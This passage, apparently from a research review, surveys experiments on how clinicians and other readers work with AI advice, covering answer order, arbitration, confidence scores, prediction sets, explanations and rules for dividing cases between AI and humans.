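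Forcing also made the system less pleasant to use. Participants rated the forcing conditions as more complex, and they handled wrong suggestions best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. Forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped others. When the AI was wrong, it raised their share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

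In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the X-ray, and eight saw it only after giving a provisional answer. The majority view of 10 to 13 expert radiologists served as the standard.

The radiologists who saw everything at once agreed with the AI on 91% of findings, against 89% for those who answered before seeing the AI's judgement. The two groups' accuracy was 91% and 90%, respectively, and the AI's was 94%. Accuracy is a weak measure here because only 7% of the findings were present, so a reader who called every finding absent would have scored 93%. The AI's advantage was in avoiding false alarms. About 52% of the findings it flagged were present, compared with 42% and 39% of those the two groups reported, respectively. The radiologists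 missed slightly fewer findings than the AI.

Answering first did not take noticeably longer. The two groups' median times per image were 152 and 139 seconds, and times varied widely between people. But the radiologists who answered first found the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, and they rated its help with speed at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.2. With so few participants, chance could explain some of these differences. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the second step felt like an interruption because it reopened work the radiologists had just finished.

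Patients may prefer doctors to form a view before receiving the AI's support, although doctors found this order less useful. Participants in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, which used written descriptions of consultations, said without prompting that they wanted this order.

### A trial with a language model

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared having the physician give a judgement before seeing the AI's with having the AI go first. Each of the 70 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases, the same ones that Goh, Gallo and colleagues used in their GPT-4 trial. The AI was a version of GPT-4 with special instructions but no extra training. It analysed the case, then summarised where it and the physician agreed and differed, with brief criticism of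 each diagnosis.

In the AI-first group, 27 clinicians pasted in the case and saw the AI's analysis before answering. They could then ask for the joint summary. In the AI-second group, 43 clinicians answered using conventional resources, such as medical databases and Google, and then pasted in the case with their answers. They could revise their answers after seeing the AI's analysis and the summary. Graders scored each answer on a 19-point scale for its diagnoses, evidence and next steps, without knowing where it came from.

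Clinicians who used the AI first averaged 85%, and those who used it second averaged 82%. The second group had averaged 75% with conventional resources alone before using the AI, so their improvement includes anything they would have gained from a second look without it. The 85% comes from different clinicians, so comparing it with the 75% avoids this problem.

These results favour redesigning the assistance over giving physicians ordinary access to a chatbot. In the earlier trial, access to GPT-4 hardly changed physicians' scores. Unaided physicians scored about the same in both trials, and so did the AI alone, so a better model probably does not explain the larger gain in the later trial. Greater familiarity with AI might explain some of it, since 32% of participants in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one.

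It is less clear which part of the redesign helped. Every clinician in the newer trial was told to paste in the whole case, and a carefully written set of instructions supplied the rest of the prompt. Physicians in the earlier trial had to write their own prompts. This difference could account for much of the gain, regardless of the order of the answers or what the summary added.

Neither order produced synergy, since the AI alone averaged 87%, higher than either group. (The abstract gives 90%, which appears to be the median.) The AI's score may be too low, because it listed seven next steps without being asked to rank them, and the graders counted only the first three.

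The results also don't show that assisted clinicians are as good as the AI, or that the two orders are equally good. None of these differences was statistically significant, but a small trial can easily miss a real difference. To show equivalence, researchers choose in advance the largest difference that would not matter, say 3 points, and check that the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. Here the interval for the difference between the orders ran from 7.6 points in favour of AI first to 1.7 points in favour of AI second. Everett and colleagues planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. The comparison with AI alone is even weaker, because it rests on 30 AI answers to six cases.

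The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, and the difference was significant. This was one of several secondary comparisons, so the result needs replicating, but it counts against the idea that the human should always go first. The AI-first group was also about a minute faster per case. That difference became significant, at 92 seconds, only when the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions.

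The AI-second group may have done worse because its second opinion was not independent. The model was instructed to analyse the case before considering the clinician's answers, but it received both at once. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them. When it had not, its list contained all three diagnoses from a clinician on the same case only 3% of the time. An AI that repeats the clinician's diagnoses adds less and may make her more confident in a mistake. A simple remedy, at least in principle, is for the software to store the AI's analysis before giving the AI the clinician's.

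### Does committing first entrench mistakes?

Someone who has written down an answer may feel bound to defend it. Asking for the human's judgement first would then replace anchoring on the AI's answer with anchoring on their own. It would also increase automation neglect, the tendency to give the AI's advice too little weight, which already keeps many assisted readers from performing as well as the AI alone.

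The veterinary study supports this objection. The radiologists who answered first changed only 5% of the answers on which they and the AI differed. Their final answers still differed from the AI's on 11% of findings, and the AI was about 4 percentage points more accurate, so it must have been right in roughly two thirds of those disagreements. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, a study of Google's AMIE, found that clinicians also tended to stay close to their first list of diagnoses. The researchers suspect that asking clinicians for a list before showing them the AI's strengthened this tendency.

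Whether answering first helps may depend on how difficult the case is. In *The Devil's Advocate*, 30 specialists in rehabilitation medicine diagnosed swallowing disorders from videos. Answering first helped with cases of medium difficulty but could hurt with difficult ones, where the doctors resisted a contradiction from the AI that threatened their standing as experts. Seeing the AI's answer while reading the video provoked less resistance but risked automation bias in simpler cases.

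But clinicians who answer first do not always become entrenched. In the AI-second group of the trial by Everett and colleagues, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after the clinicians saw the AI's analysis and fell in 8%. *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, a study in which physicians thought aloud as they made diagnoses, found that they were most accurate when the AI's advice came after their own answer. These physicians processed the clinical information more thoroughly, were better at telling good advice from bad, and gained more from good advice that contradicted them. The radiologists in the veterinary study may have responded differently because they saw only probabilities and flags, which gave them little reason to change their minds, but no experiment here tests that explanation in isolation.

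The clearest test of both effects comes from education, in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026). Yan randomly assigned trainee teachers to judge classroom situations before seeing advice drafted with GPT-4, after seeing it, or without AI. For each situation, they chose a teaching plan and a reason for it, and an answer counted as correct only if both matched an expert panel's choices. Half of the advice was deliberately wrong.

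| Advice | Human first | AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 53.5% correct | 37.3% correct |
| Right | 65.2% correct | 66.2% correct |

Participants who answered before seeing the AI's advice copied wrong advice completely in 25.8% of cases, compared with 46.8% for those who saw the advice first. With good advice, the difference was small and not significant, but Yan notes that the experiment could not establish equivalence.

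The overall effect depends on how often the AI is wrong. If its error rate is e, and answering first gains g points when the AI is wrong but loses l points when it is right, answering first improves accuracy only if

e·g > (1 − e)·l

In Yan's experiment, g was about 16 and l about 1, so answering first would help overall if the AI were wrong more than about 6% of the time. But the confidence interval for l extends to about 12, and at that value the AI would have to be wrong more than 40% of the time. On the X-ray findings with the most reliable standard, Fogliato and colleagues' figures give g = 4 and l = 2, with wide margins of error. With those values, answering first would help overall only if the AI were wrong in more than a third of cases, but across all findings it was wrong in 6%.

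Asking for the human's judgement first suits a weak AI system better than a strong one, because it mainly prevents people from accepting wrong outputs, and a strong AI produces few of them. Assisted readers fall short of the AI mostly when the AI is strong, so this remedy helps least in the cases where they fall furthest short.

### Two independent readings and a tie-breaker

Arbitration avoids entrenchment by taking disagreements away from the person who gave the first answer. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines a simple version for yes-or-no decisions. A human and an AI system answer independently. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second human decides. At least one human therefore always supports the final decision. The method resembles the double reading that some screening programmes use.

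Under this rule, the final answer differs from the AI's only when both humans reject it. The arrangement is therefore more accurate than the AI if two humans who agree are more likely to be right than the AI is. Suppose each human is right with probability h and the AI with probability a, and all their errors are independent. The condition is then

(h/(1 − h))² > a/(1 − a)

A human who is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1 of being right. If two such humans give the same answer and the AI gives a different one, the odds that they are right are 16 to 1, before counting the AI's answer. Using their answer in those cases would improve on any AI system that is less than 94% accurate, even one much more accurate than either human alone.

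This result is fragile because people with the same training tend to make the same mistakes. The table shows 1,000 cases if the AI is right 90% of the time and each human 80%. In the right-hand column, the second human is also wrong in half the cases where the first is.

| | Independent human errors | Shared human errors |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors corrected | 64 | 70 |
| Correct AI outputs overturned | 36 | 90 |
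| Final accuracy | 92.8% | 88.0% |

The same rule beats the AI by 2.8 points in one column and falls 2 points short of it in the other. In both, the tie-breaker reads 260 of the 1,000 cases. Berger and colleagues similarly conclude from their own analysis that arbitration can beat both the AI and a three-person majority vote when the AI is slightly more accurate than the humans and their errors are not too closely related. When the AI is better and everyone tends to make the same errors, arbitration does worse than the AI alone.

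Berger and colleagues also applied the rule to six existing datasets, on skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and predictions of rearrest. It was up to 10 points more accurate than a majority vote of three humans and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. That is useful to an organisation that already pays several people to judge each case, but a human majority is easier to beat than a strong AI. The tie-breaking votes also came from answers people had already given for other purposes. A real tie-breaker might know that a colleague and an AI had disagreed and be inclined to side with the colleague.

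## Showing uncertainty, giving reasons and withholding advice

Besides changing who answers first, designers can also change what the AI shows. They can add a measure of confidence, a list of possible answers or a written explanation, or they can show nothing in some cases. They hope these changes will help readers follow the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

### What a calibrated score tells the reader

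When an AI's scores are calibrated, about 80% of the X-rays it gives an 80% probability of a fracture do show one. Raw scores are often too high or too low, but developers can correct them using cases with known answers. They sort these cases into narrow bands by raw score, then replace each raw score with the share of positive cases in its band. If 65% of the X-rays with a raw score of 80% show a fracture, the corrected score is 65%.

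A calibrated score can still be uninformative. If 10% of a clinic's X-rays show a fracture, an AI system that gave every X-ray a score of 10% would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help clinicians tell which X-rays show one.

Even an informative score can mislead a reader who doesn't know how much it overlaps with her own evidence. Suppose half of the scans sent to a radiologist show a tumour. On one scan she sees a shadow that raises the probability to 80%, and the AI's calibrated score is also 80%. If the score is based on the same shadow, the probability stays at 80%, but if it is based on independent evidence, the probability rises to 94%. A radiologist who would recommend surgery only above 90% needs to know which is the case, and she can't tell from the score.

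A very high score doesn't solve this problem. In the safe arrangement from *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, one partner corrects only the other's obvious errors, but a probability close to 0 or 100% is not enough to make an error obvious.

### How much detail a confidence score needs

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, compared ways of showing an AI's confidence. In 2024 they asked 2,000 online participants to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web, earned a bonus for each correct answer, and learned after each answer whether the statement was true. The AI was GPT-4o without web access, and its confidence scores were calibrated as described above.

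For some statements, participants saw the AI's exact score. For others, they saw one of three values (24%, 57% or 81%), each the average of a range of scores. For a further set, they saw no score and knew only what share of all the statements was true. They were right 68.9% of the time without scores, 72.3% with exact scores and 72.5% with the three values. Seeing scores therefore made people more accurate, but exact scores had no measurable advantage over the three values.

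The middle of the three values shows people that the AI is unsure, so the three values are more than a plain recommendation. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) compared a plain recommendation with the full score more directly. According to Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, they found that people made better decisions with the plain recommendation, in a setting where people knew nothing that the AI didn't. The AI alone would do better still in such a setting.

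In the fact-checking experiment, people seem to have misjudged themselves more than they misjudged the AI. An earlier group of 1,501 participants also learned the truth after each answer, yet 29% of the statements they reported as definitely false were true. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own evidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for correcting the weight they gave the AI. They did not register this part of the analysis in advance.

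The radiologists in the earlier chest X-ray experiment made the opposite error, giving their own reading about the right weight and the AI's far too little. This may be because professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. A display that made the AI look more trustworthy might therefore help radiologists more than it would help these fact-checkers.

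A designer could also exaggerate the scores for people who respond too weakly to them, for example by showing 90% instead of 80%. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky warn that the benefit might fade as people learn that the scores are not calibrated.

### Prediction sets

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024) consider the research on confidence scores and explanations inconclusive. They favour a method that doesn't require people to judge when to trust the AI. The AI narrows the options to a short list, called a prediction set, and the person must choose from it.

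Developers usually build these lists with conformal prediction, which guarantees how often the list contains the right answer. Suppose a hospital wants the right diagnosis on the list 90% of the time and has 99 past scans with known diagnoses.

1. For each past scan, the developers take the probability that the AI gave to the correct diagnosis and subtract it from 1. A high result means that the AI gave the correct diagnosis a low probability.
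2. They rank the 99 results from lowest to highest and use the 90th as the cutoff. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For a new scan, they list every diagnosis whose result is 0.85 or lower, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

If the AI gives a fracture 60%, a dislocation 25% and everything else less than 15%, the list contains only a fracture and a dislocation. The list is usually longer when the AI doesn't rate one diagnosis well above the rest, so the reader can also use its length to judge how uncertain the AI is. As long as new scans resemble the old ones, the right diagnosis will be on the list in 90% to 91% of cases overall, but the figure could be much lower for a rare disease.

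The guarantee also limits the reader's accuracy. If the right answer is on the list 90% of the time and she must choose from the list, she can't be right more than 90% of the time. A stronger guarantee raises this limit but makes the lists longer and less helpful. Straitouri and colleagues, whose work De Toni and colleagues extend, developed ways to find the best compromise between the two.

De Toni and colleagues report that, in a large experiment by Straitouri and colleagues, people did worse when they were allowed to depart from the list if they thought it was wrong. They sometimes found a right answer that was missing from the list, but more often they gave a wrong answer when the right one was on it.

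The varying length of the lists seems to help too. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial in which people were more accurate with conformal lists than with fixed-length lists that had the same guarantee. This comparison doesn't show whether people using conformal lists also outperformed the AI.

An example from De Toni and colleagues shows that a list with a strong guarantee is not always useful. In it, diseases A, B and C have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. A doctor never confuses B with C, but mistakes either one for A 40% of the time. When the patient has A, the doctor can only guess among the three. With all three diseases on the list, she is right in 49% of cases. If the list contains only B and C, she is right whenever the patient has either, which is 60% of the time. Conformal prediction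 can't produce this list, because it never drops the most likely disease while keeping less likely ones.

De Toni and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm that accounts for the mistakes the reader tends to make when it builds each list. It repeatedly adds the answer that most improves her expected accuracy. But in this example, a doctor using the list that maximizes her expected accuracy would never diagnose A, the most common of the three diseases. A hospital would have good reason to reject that list if A were dangerous and treatable.

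De Toni and colleagues tested both methods on distorted photographs. They simulated an expert based on the mistakes real people made when labelling the photographs unaided. With either kind of list, the simulated expert outperformed the AI at all four levels of distortion.

The simulation probably exaggerates the benefit. The simulated expert's mistakes depend only on what kind of object a photograph shows, so a photograph that the AI gets wrong is no harder for the expert than any other of the same kind. But real people and AI systems often make mistakes on the same images. The algorithm also had access to the exact model that produced the simulated answers, which nobody would have for a real expert.

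*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the guarantee may matter less to people than the length of the list or the cost of a wrong decision. It concludes that researchers still don't understand well how people use prediction sets.

### Explanations

An explanation gives the reader something to check. If the AI suspects a fracture because of a line across the wrist, a radiologist can look for the line. But an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. Explanations don't appear to reduce overreliance on AI, according to Amin and colleagues, who cite a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues as evidence that explanations may even increase it. If explanations only made people accept right and wrong outputs more often, assisted readers would come closer to the AI's accuracy but never exceed it. For synergy, explanations have to help people tell right outputs from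 wrong ones.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested explanations with 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans. A control group worked without AI, and three other groups saw GPT-4's output in different formats. The gains below are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

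| Format of the AI's output | Accuracy of the AI alone | Gain over radiologists without AI | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% for the first diagnosis | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

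Only the step-by-step reasoning produced a clear gain. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helped radiologists notice the AI's mistakes, but their results only partly support this. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses far less often with the reasoning than with the list of five, but about as often as with a single diagnosis and little explanation. When the diagnosis was right, they accepted it 91% of the time if the reasoning was sound and 94% if it was flawed, so errors in the reasoning don't seem to have made them less likely to accept it. These figures come from different cases, so the comparison is rough.

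Asking GPT-4 for its reasoning also improved its diagnoses, which may account for part of the gain. Spitzer and colleagues checked this using only cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. Radiologists scored 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% with a single diagnosis, but the difference was not significant. This check excludes cases where the AI's help may have mattered most, and radiologists still did better with the reasoning in another analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's mistakes. The experiment is therefore better evidence for asking the AI to reason than for having radiologists read its reasoning.

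The list of five diagnoses resembles a prediction set, but it had a fixed length and no guarantee of how often it would include the right diagnosis. When the right diagnosis was on the list, it was always in first or second place, so the other three places never helped. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete and discourages doctors from considering other diagnoses. Shorter lists in easy cases might have done less harm.

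Each format had only 23 to 30 radiologists. The model was a version of GPT-4 from early 2024, and newer models may give better explanations. But as Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge, a written explanation may not reflect how a model reached its answer. If it doesn't, checking the explanation won't verify the answer.

### When showing nothing is better

Withholding the AI's output can help people who would misuse it or stop looking for evidence themselves. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky offer a test for when to withhold an AI's scores, based on V(x), the probability that a person decides correctly after seeing a calibrated score of x.

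Suppose an AI system gives half of a set of statements a score of 30% and the other half 70%. A designer can show the separate scores, or hide the difference by showing 50% for every statement, which is still calibrated. Hiding it is better if

V(50%) > ½ V(30%) + ½ V(70%)

The designer should hide the separate scores if people relax when they see 30% or 70% and are right 65% of the time, but search harder when they see 50% and are right 68% of the time. If people are instead right 70% of the time with the separate scores, the designer should show them.

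In the fact-checking experiment, showing every score worked best. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's score was 100% than when it was 50%, but this did little harm to their own judgement, and the benefit of seeing the score outweighed that harm. The balance can differ elsewhere. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky cite a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which more precise AI output reduced effort by nearly 40% and people decided better with a less precise system. Hiding the AI's middling scores might also have helped the radiologists who did worse when it was uncertain.

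The test assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the score she sees. This assumption fails if the cases that are easy for the AI are also easy for her, because she will then do well on them even without seeing the score. Participants who saw no scores were right more often than the test predicted, at 68.9% instead of 67.3%. The error was small, perhaps because people's judgements correlated only weakly with GPT-4o's (between 0.13 and 0.20). Amin and colleagues object that the assumption usually fails when the human and the AI share evidence. A radiologist and an AI system that read the same scan probably share a lot of evidence, so a hospital would need to test directly whether hiding scores helps.

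Withholding advice can prevent harm, but the reader then does no better than she would unaided. It can therefore help a team beat a strong AI system only if she is more accurate than the AI on the cases where she gets no advice. Fact-checkers had this advantage when GPT-4o was least certain. On statements with a score of 50%, where following the AI would be no better than chance, they were right 62% of the time.

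### Training AI on what readers miss

Developers usually train an AI system to be as accurate as possible on its own, but they could instead train it to be right where readers tend to be wrong. Amin and colleagues prove that a system's value to a particular reader can range from zero to many times its value when used alone.

Suppose a radiologist finds 80 of 100 cancers. System A finds the same 80 and 10 more. System B finds only 75, but these include 18 of the 20 that she misses. If the clinic follows up every case that she or the system flags, it finds 90 cancers with system A and 98 with system B. System B is therefore the better assistant, even though it finds fewer cancers on its own, provided that it doesn't raise many more false alarms.

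The clinic still might not need the radiologist. Systems A and B together would also find at least 98 cancers, because A finds every cancer she does. Training an AI system to cover a reader's weaknesses makes her work more accurate, but it doesn't give her any knowledge that another AI system lacks. A fair test would therefore compare the team with the best AI available, including combinations of systems, not just with the system trained to assist her.

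The closest evidence comes from an algorithm by De Toni and colleagues that builds lists around a reader's mistakes. On the photographs, it improved on the best conformal lists by at most 1.4 percentage points. The gain was larger in tests on artificial data with weaker simulated experts, reaching 4.8 points in one comparison. A real system would need a record of each reader's mistakes, and developers would have to keep that record up to date as the reader learned.

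### Which designs beat the AI alone

The table compares the designs that have results for the AI alone. The figures for prediction sets come from the second-highest level of distortion.

| Design | Task | Human with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact confidence scores | Fact-checking | 72.3% | 73.3% |
| Three confidence values | Fact-checking | 72.5% | 73.3% |
| Explanations | Radiology cases | Below the AI in every format | Up to 80% |
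| Conformal prediction sets | Labelling photographs, simulated expert | 91.9% | 85.7% |
| Prediction sets built around the expert's mistakes | Labelling photographs, simulated expert | 92.5% | 85.7% |

No group of real people clearly beat the AI when they were free to accept or reject its output. The 1,501 earlier fact-checkers, who saw exact scores, came closest. They were right 73.5% of the time, practically the same as the AI.

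The designs that did beat the AI took some choices away from the human. Prediction sets limit the human to the answers on a list. In the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky also let the AI decide the statements on which it was confident and left the rest to people. Accuracy rose to 74.9% when people saw the AI's scores for their share and to 74.7% when they did not. Showing the scores made almost no difference once the AI had taken the cases where people tended to overrule it wrongly.

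A stronger AI system would probably widen the gap between assisted readers and the AI alone. With web access, GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, was right on 86.4% of a sample of the statements. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky project that people who saw its scores would be right 83.0% of the time. They did not test this with people, and they assume that people would respond to each score as they did in 2024. The researchers also checked 20 statements on which the model disagreed with the reference answer and found 12 of those answers wrong or ambiguous, so the model was probably more accurate than 86.4%.

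## Dividing cases between the AI and the human

The fact-checking was most accurate when the AI judged the statements it was confident about and people judged the rest. The third position in the dispute is to divide cases like this and have the AI and people decide few of them together.

### Rajpurkar and Topol's proposal

Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued for this approach in a July 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*. They call it role separation, because the AI and the radiologist have distinct tasks or cases. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the society that publishes the journal, describes their three models:

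- **AI first:** The AI does the early work, such as gathering the patient's history from medical records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
- **Doctor first:** The radiologist interprets the scan, and the AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- **Case allocation:** Depending on how complex and clear a case is, it goes to the AI, to a radiologist or to both.

In Rajpurkar's research, radiologists who saw the AI's output showed both automation bias and automation neglect, although he told Radiology Today that combining human judgement with machine precision had once seemed certain to give better results. A radiologist who never sees the AI's output for a case can't make either mistake.

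Only case allocation fully achieves this. In the other two models, the AI and the radiologist work on the same patient, and one can pass mistakes on to the other. If the AI's summary of the records leaves out a recent fall, the radiologist may never learn of it. Rajpurkar and Topol also suggest that a trauma centre could have the AI do the first review of chest X-rays overnight. If a radiologist checks those readings in the morning, she is again reading with AI assistance and faces the same temptations.

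Role separation works best when people and AI systems make different mistakes. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, a 2026 review, says that their errors overlap only partly. People often miss things because they are tired or distracted, while AI systems tend to fail on unfamiliar kinds of cases or when they lack context. There is therefore reason to expect some benefit from dividing the work, but a hospital still has to find out which cases suit the AI and which suit people.

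The editorial is a proposal, and its authors call for pilot programmes to measure accuracy, efficiency, radiologists' satisfaction and patient outcomes. Rajpurkar also co-authored the chest X-ray experiment with 227 radiologists, so the editorial is not independent of the evidence already described. He has a commercial interest too, as a co-founder of a2z Radiology AI, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*.

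### How deferral works

A deferral rule sends some cases to the AI alone and others to a human. A hospital could build one in four steps:

1. Sort past cases with known answers into groups, using something it can observe before anyone decides, such as the AI's score or the type of image.
2. Estimate how often the AI and the human are wrong in each group.
3. Put a cost on those errors, and add the cost of the human's time to the human's total.
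4. Send each new case to whichever party has the lower total cost for its group.

If an error costs m and a human reading costs C, a case should go to the human when

m × (AI's error rate − human's error rate) > C

The table shows an invented example with 1,000 X-rays of possible fractures.

| Group | X-rays | AI's confidence | AI's errors | Radiologist's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images | 600 | High | 12 (2%) | 30 (5%) |
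| Overlapping bones | 250 | Low | 50 (20%) | 25 (10%) |
| Blurred images | 150 | Low | 45 (30%) | 60 (40%) |
| All | 1,000 | | 107 | 115 |

The radiologist is more accurate than the AI only when bones overlap. If she reads those 250 X-rays and the AI decides the rest, they make 12 + 25 + 45 = 82 errors, fewer than either would make alone. This division reduces errors without either becoming more skilled or having to judge the other's advice.

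The cost of her time also matters. At $10 a reading, the 250 X-rays cost $2,500 and she prevents 25 errors, or $100 per error prevented. If the average error does less than $100 of harm, the AI should decide everything. It should also decide everything if it is even slightly more accurate in every group. Deferring to people can beat a strong AI system only if someone can identify in advance a group of cases in which people are better.

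### Confidence thresholds and learned rules

The simplest deferral rule is a confidence threshold, which gives people every case where the AI is unsure. In the example, the radiologist would read the blurred images as well as those with overlapping bones. The total would be 12 + 25 + 60 = 97 errors. That is fewer than the AI or the radiologist would make alone, but 15 more than with the best split, and the threshold also requires 150 more readings.

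The threshold does worse because it doesn't account for the radiologist's errors. When the AI has low confidence on a blurred image, it may well be wrong, but the radiologist is even more likely to be wrong.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) introduced the term "learning to defer". Earlier methods gave an AI system a fixed penalty for passing on a case, whoever received it. The paper's method instead uses the human's past decisions to train the system, penalizing it for its own errors on cases it keeps and for the human's errors on cases it passes on. The system therefore learns to keep cases that the human tends to get wrong.

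Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treat deferral as one more answer the AI can give. For a possible fracture, the answers would be "fracture", "no fracture" and "ask the radiologist". Training rewards the last answer in cases where the radiologist was right. They prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, this leads to the best possible rule when all errors are equally costly and human time is free. It defers when

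probability that the human is right > probability that the AI's most likely answer is right

For overlapping bones, the radiologist is right 90% of the time and the AI 80%, so she should decide. For blurred images, she is right 60% of the time and the AI 70%, so the AI should decide.

A learned rule needs more data than a threshold because it requires records of human decisions on many cases whose correct answers later became known. The rule also depends on who made those decisions. If a resident on the night shift is wrong on 25% of the images with overlapping bones, the AI should handle those cases at night, even though they should go to the specialist during the day.

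### The best allocation in the radiology experiment

Agarwal and colleagues used their chest X-ray experiment to calculate who should decide which cases. At each level of the AI's prediction, they compared the AI alone, the radiologist alone and the radiologist with the AI. They set the cost of a radiologist's time at $10 per patient, about what they had paid, and the AI's cost at zero. Judging by their treatment recommendations, the radiologists typically considered a false alarm half as bad as a missed finding. Since the dollar cost of a missed finding is unknown, Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for a wide range of values.

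The main results are for airspace opacity, one of the experiment's two broad findings. If a missed finding costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As the cost rises, more cases should go to radiologists, up to 51%. Most of those should go to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's prediction.

An unassisted radiologist spent 2.8 minutes on each patient and made errors equivalent to about 12.4 missed findings per 100 cases. Dividing cases to minimize harmful errors would lower that rate and also save $4.90 per patient in radiologists' time.

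Few decisions are joint because the AI's predictions mostly made radiologists more accurate on cases where the AI alone was more accurate still, and radiologists were no faster with its help. Where the AI was unsure, radiologists did better than the AI, but they did best without its predictions. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists and AI should mainly handle separate cases instead of deciding cases together.

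If radiologists weighed the evidence correctly, every case they received should come with the AI's prediction. At a cost of $10,000 per missed finding, 79% of cases should then go to a radiologist assisted by the AI, and the AI should decide the other 21%, where the radiologist would make the same decision. The case for separating the roles therefore depends on radiologists' errors in weighing evidence, and training that corrected those errors would weaken it.

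The estimated savings may be hard to achieve in a real hospital because the calculation considers one finding at a time. If a radiologist must look at an X-ray for any reason, the hospital still pays for most of her time. Suppose the AI could safely decide each finding in 49% of patients, independently of the others. With two findings to check, 24% of X-rays would need no radiologist, and with eight, only 0.3% would. Findings are not actually independent, so the true share would be higher, but it could still be far below 49%.

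Agarwal and colleagues got similar results for their other broad finding, and when they used the time radiologists actually spent instead of a flat $10. But the best choice is uncertain when the AI gives a probability above 80%, because they had few such cases. They also calculated the policy from past readings and did not test it on new patients.

### Retrospective tests in medical imaging

Two earlier studies tested deferral on records of past patients. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig and colleagues, 2022) simulated decision referral on mammograms from Germany's national screening programme. The AI decided the examinations it was confident about and referred the rest to a radiologist. On its own, the AI was less accurate than the average radiologist. The split raised sensitivity by 2.6 percentage points and specificity by 1.0 point compared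 with the radiologists, with the AI deciding 63% of the examinations. An AI system can therefore be useful for some cases even if it is less accurate than radiologists overall.

CoDoC, a system from Google researchers (Dvijotham et al., 2023), learns from past cases in which ranges of the AI's score the AI is more reliable than clinicians, and divides new cases accordingly. On British mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual double reading, without missing more cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it reduced false alarms by 5% to 15%, but only for three of the five commercial AI systems tested.

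In both studies, the clinicians had made their decisions during ordinary work, before anyone divided the cases. The simulations assume that they would decide a referred case the same way if they saw only referred cases. Screening trials that route mammograms by AI score can test that assumption, as can experiments that change which cases people receive.

### A prospective test with fact-checkers

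Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky ran such an experiment in their fact-checking study. They used one group's results to design the division of cases, then tested it on 2,000 new people in September 2024. This is stronger evidence than a simulation on old records because they chose the rule and predicted its accuracy in advance, although the participants were members of the public, not clinicians.

In one arrangement, the AI decided every statement it rated less than 33% or more than 69% likely to be true. People decided the rest and saw the AI's scores. In another arrangement, people received statements with scores between about 40% and 67%, but learned only that 57% of them were true.

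| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy in the test | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, with scores | 73.5% | 72.3% | 44.6 seconds |
| Split, with scores for people's share | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20.0 seconds |
| Split, without scores | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16.0 seconds |

The times are averages over all statements, with those the AI decided counted as zero. With scores, the split was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone, a difference that chance would not easily explain. It was also 2.6 points more accurate than people who saw the scores for every statement, and took less than half as much human time.

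A joint decision could hardly have done better than dividing the cases. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky built a statistical model that combined the AI's scores with the probabilities people reported after seeing them. It reached 75.3%, about the same as the split with scores. In this task, almost all the value of combining the AI and the human came from choosing which of them should decide each case.

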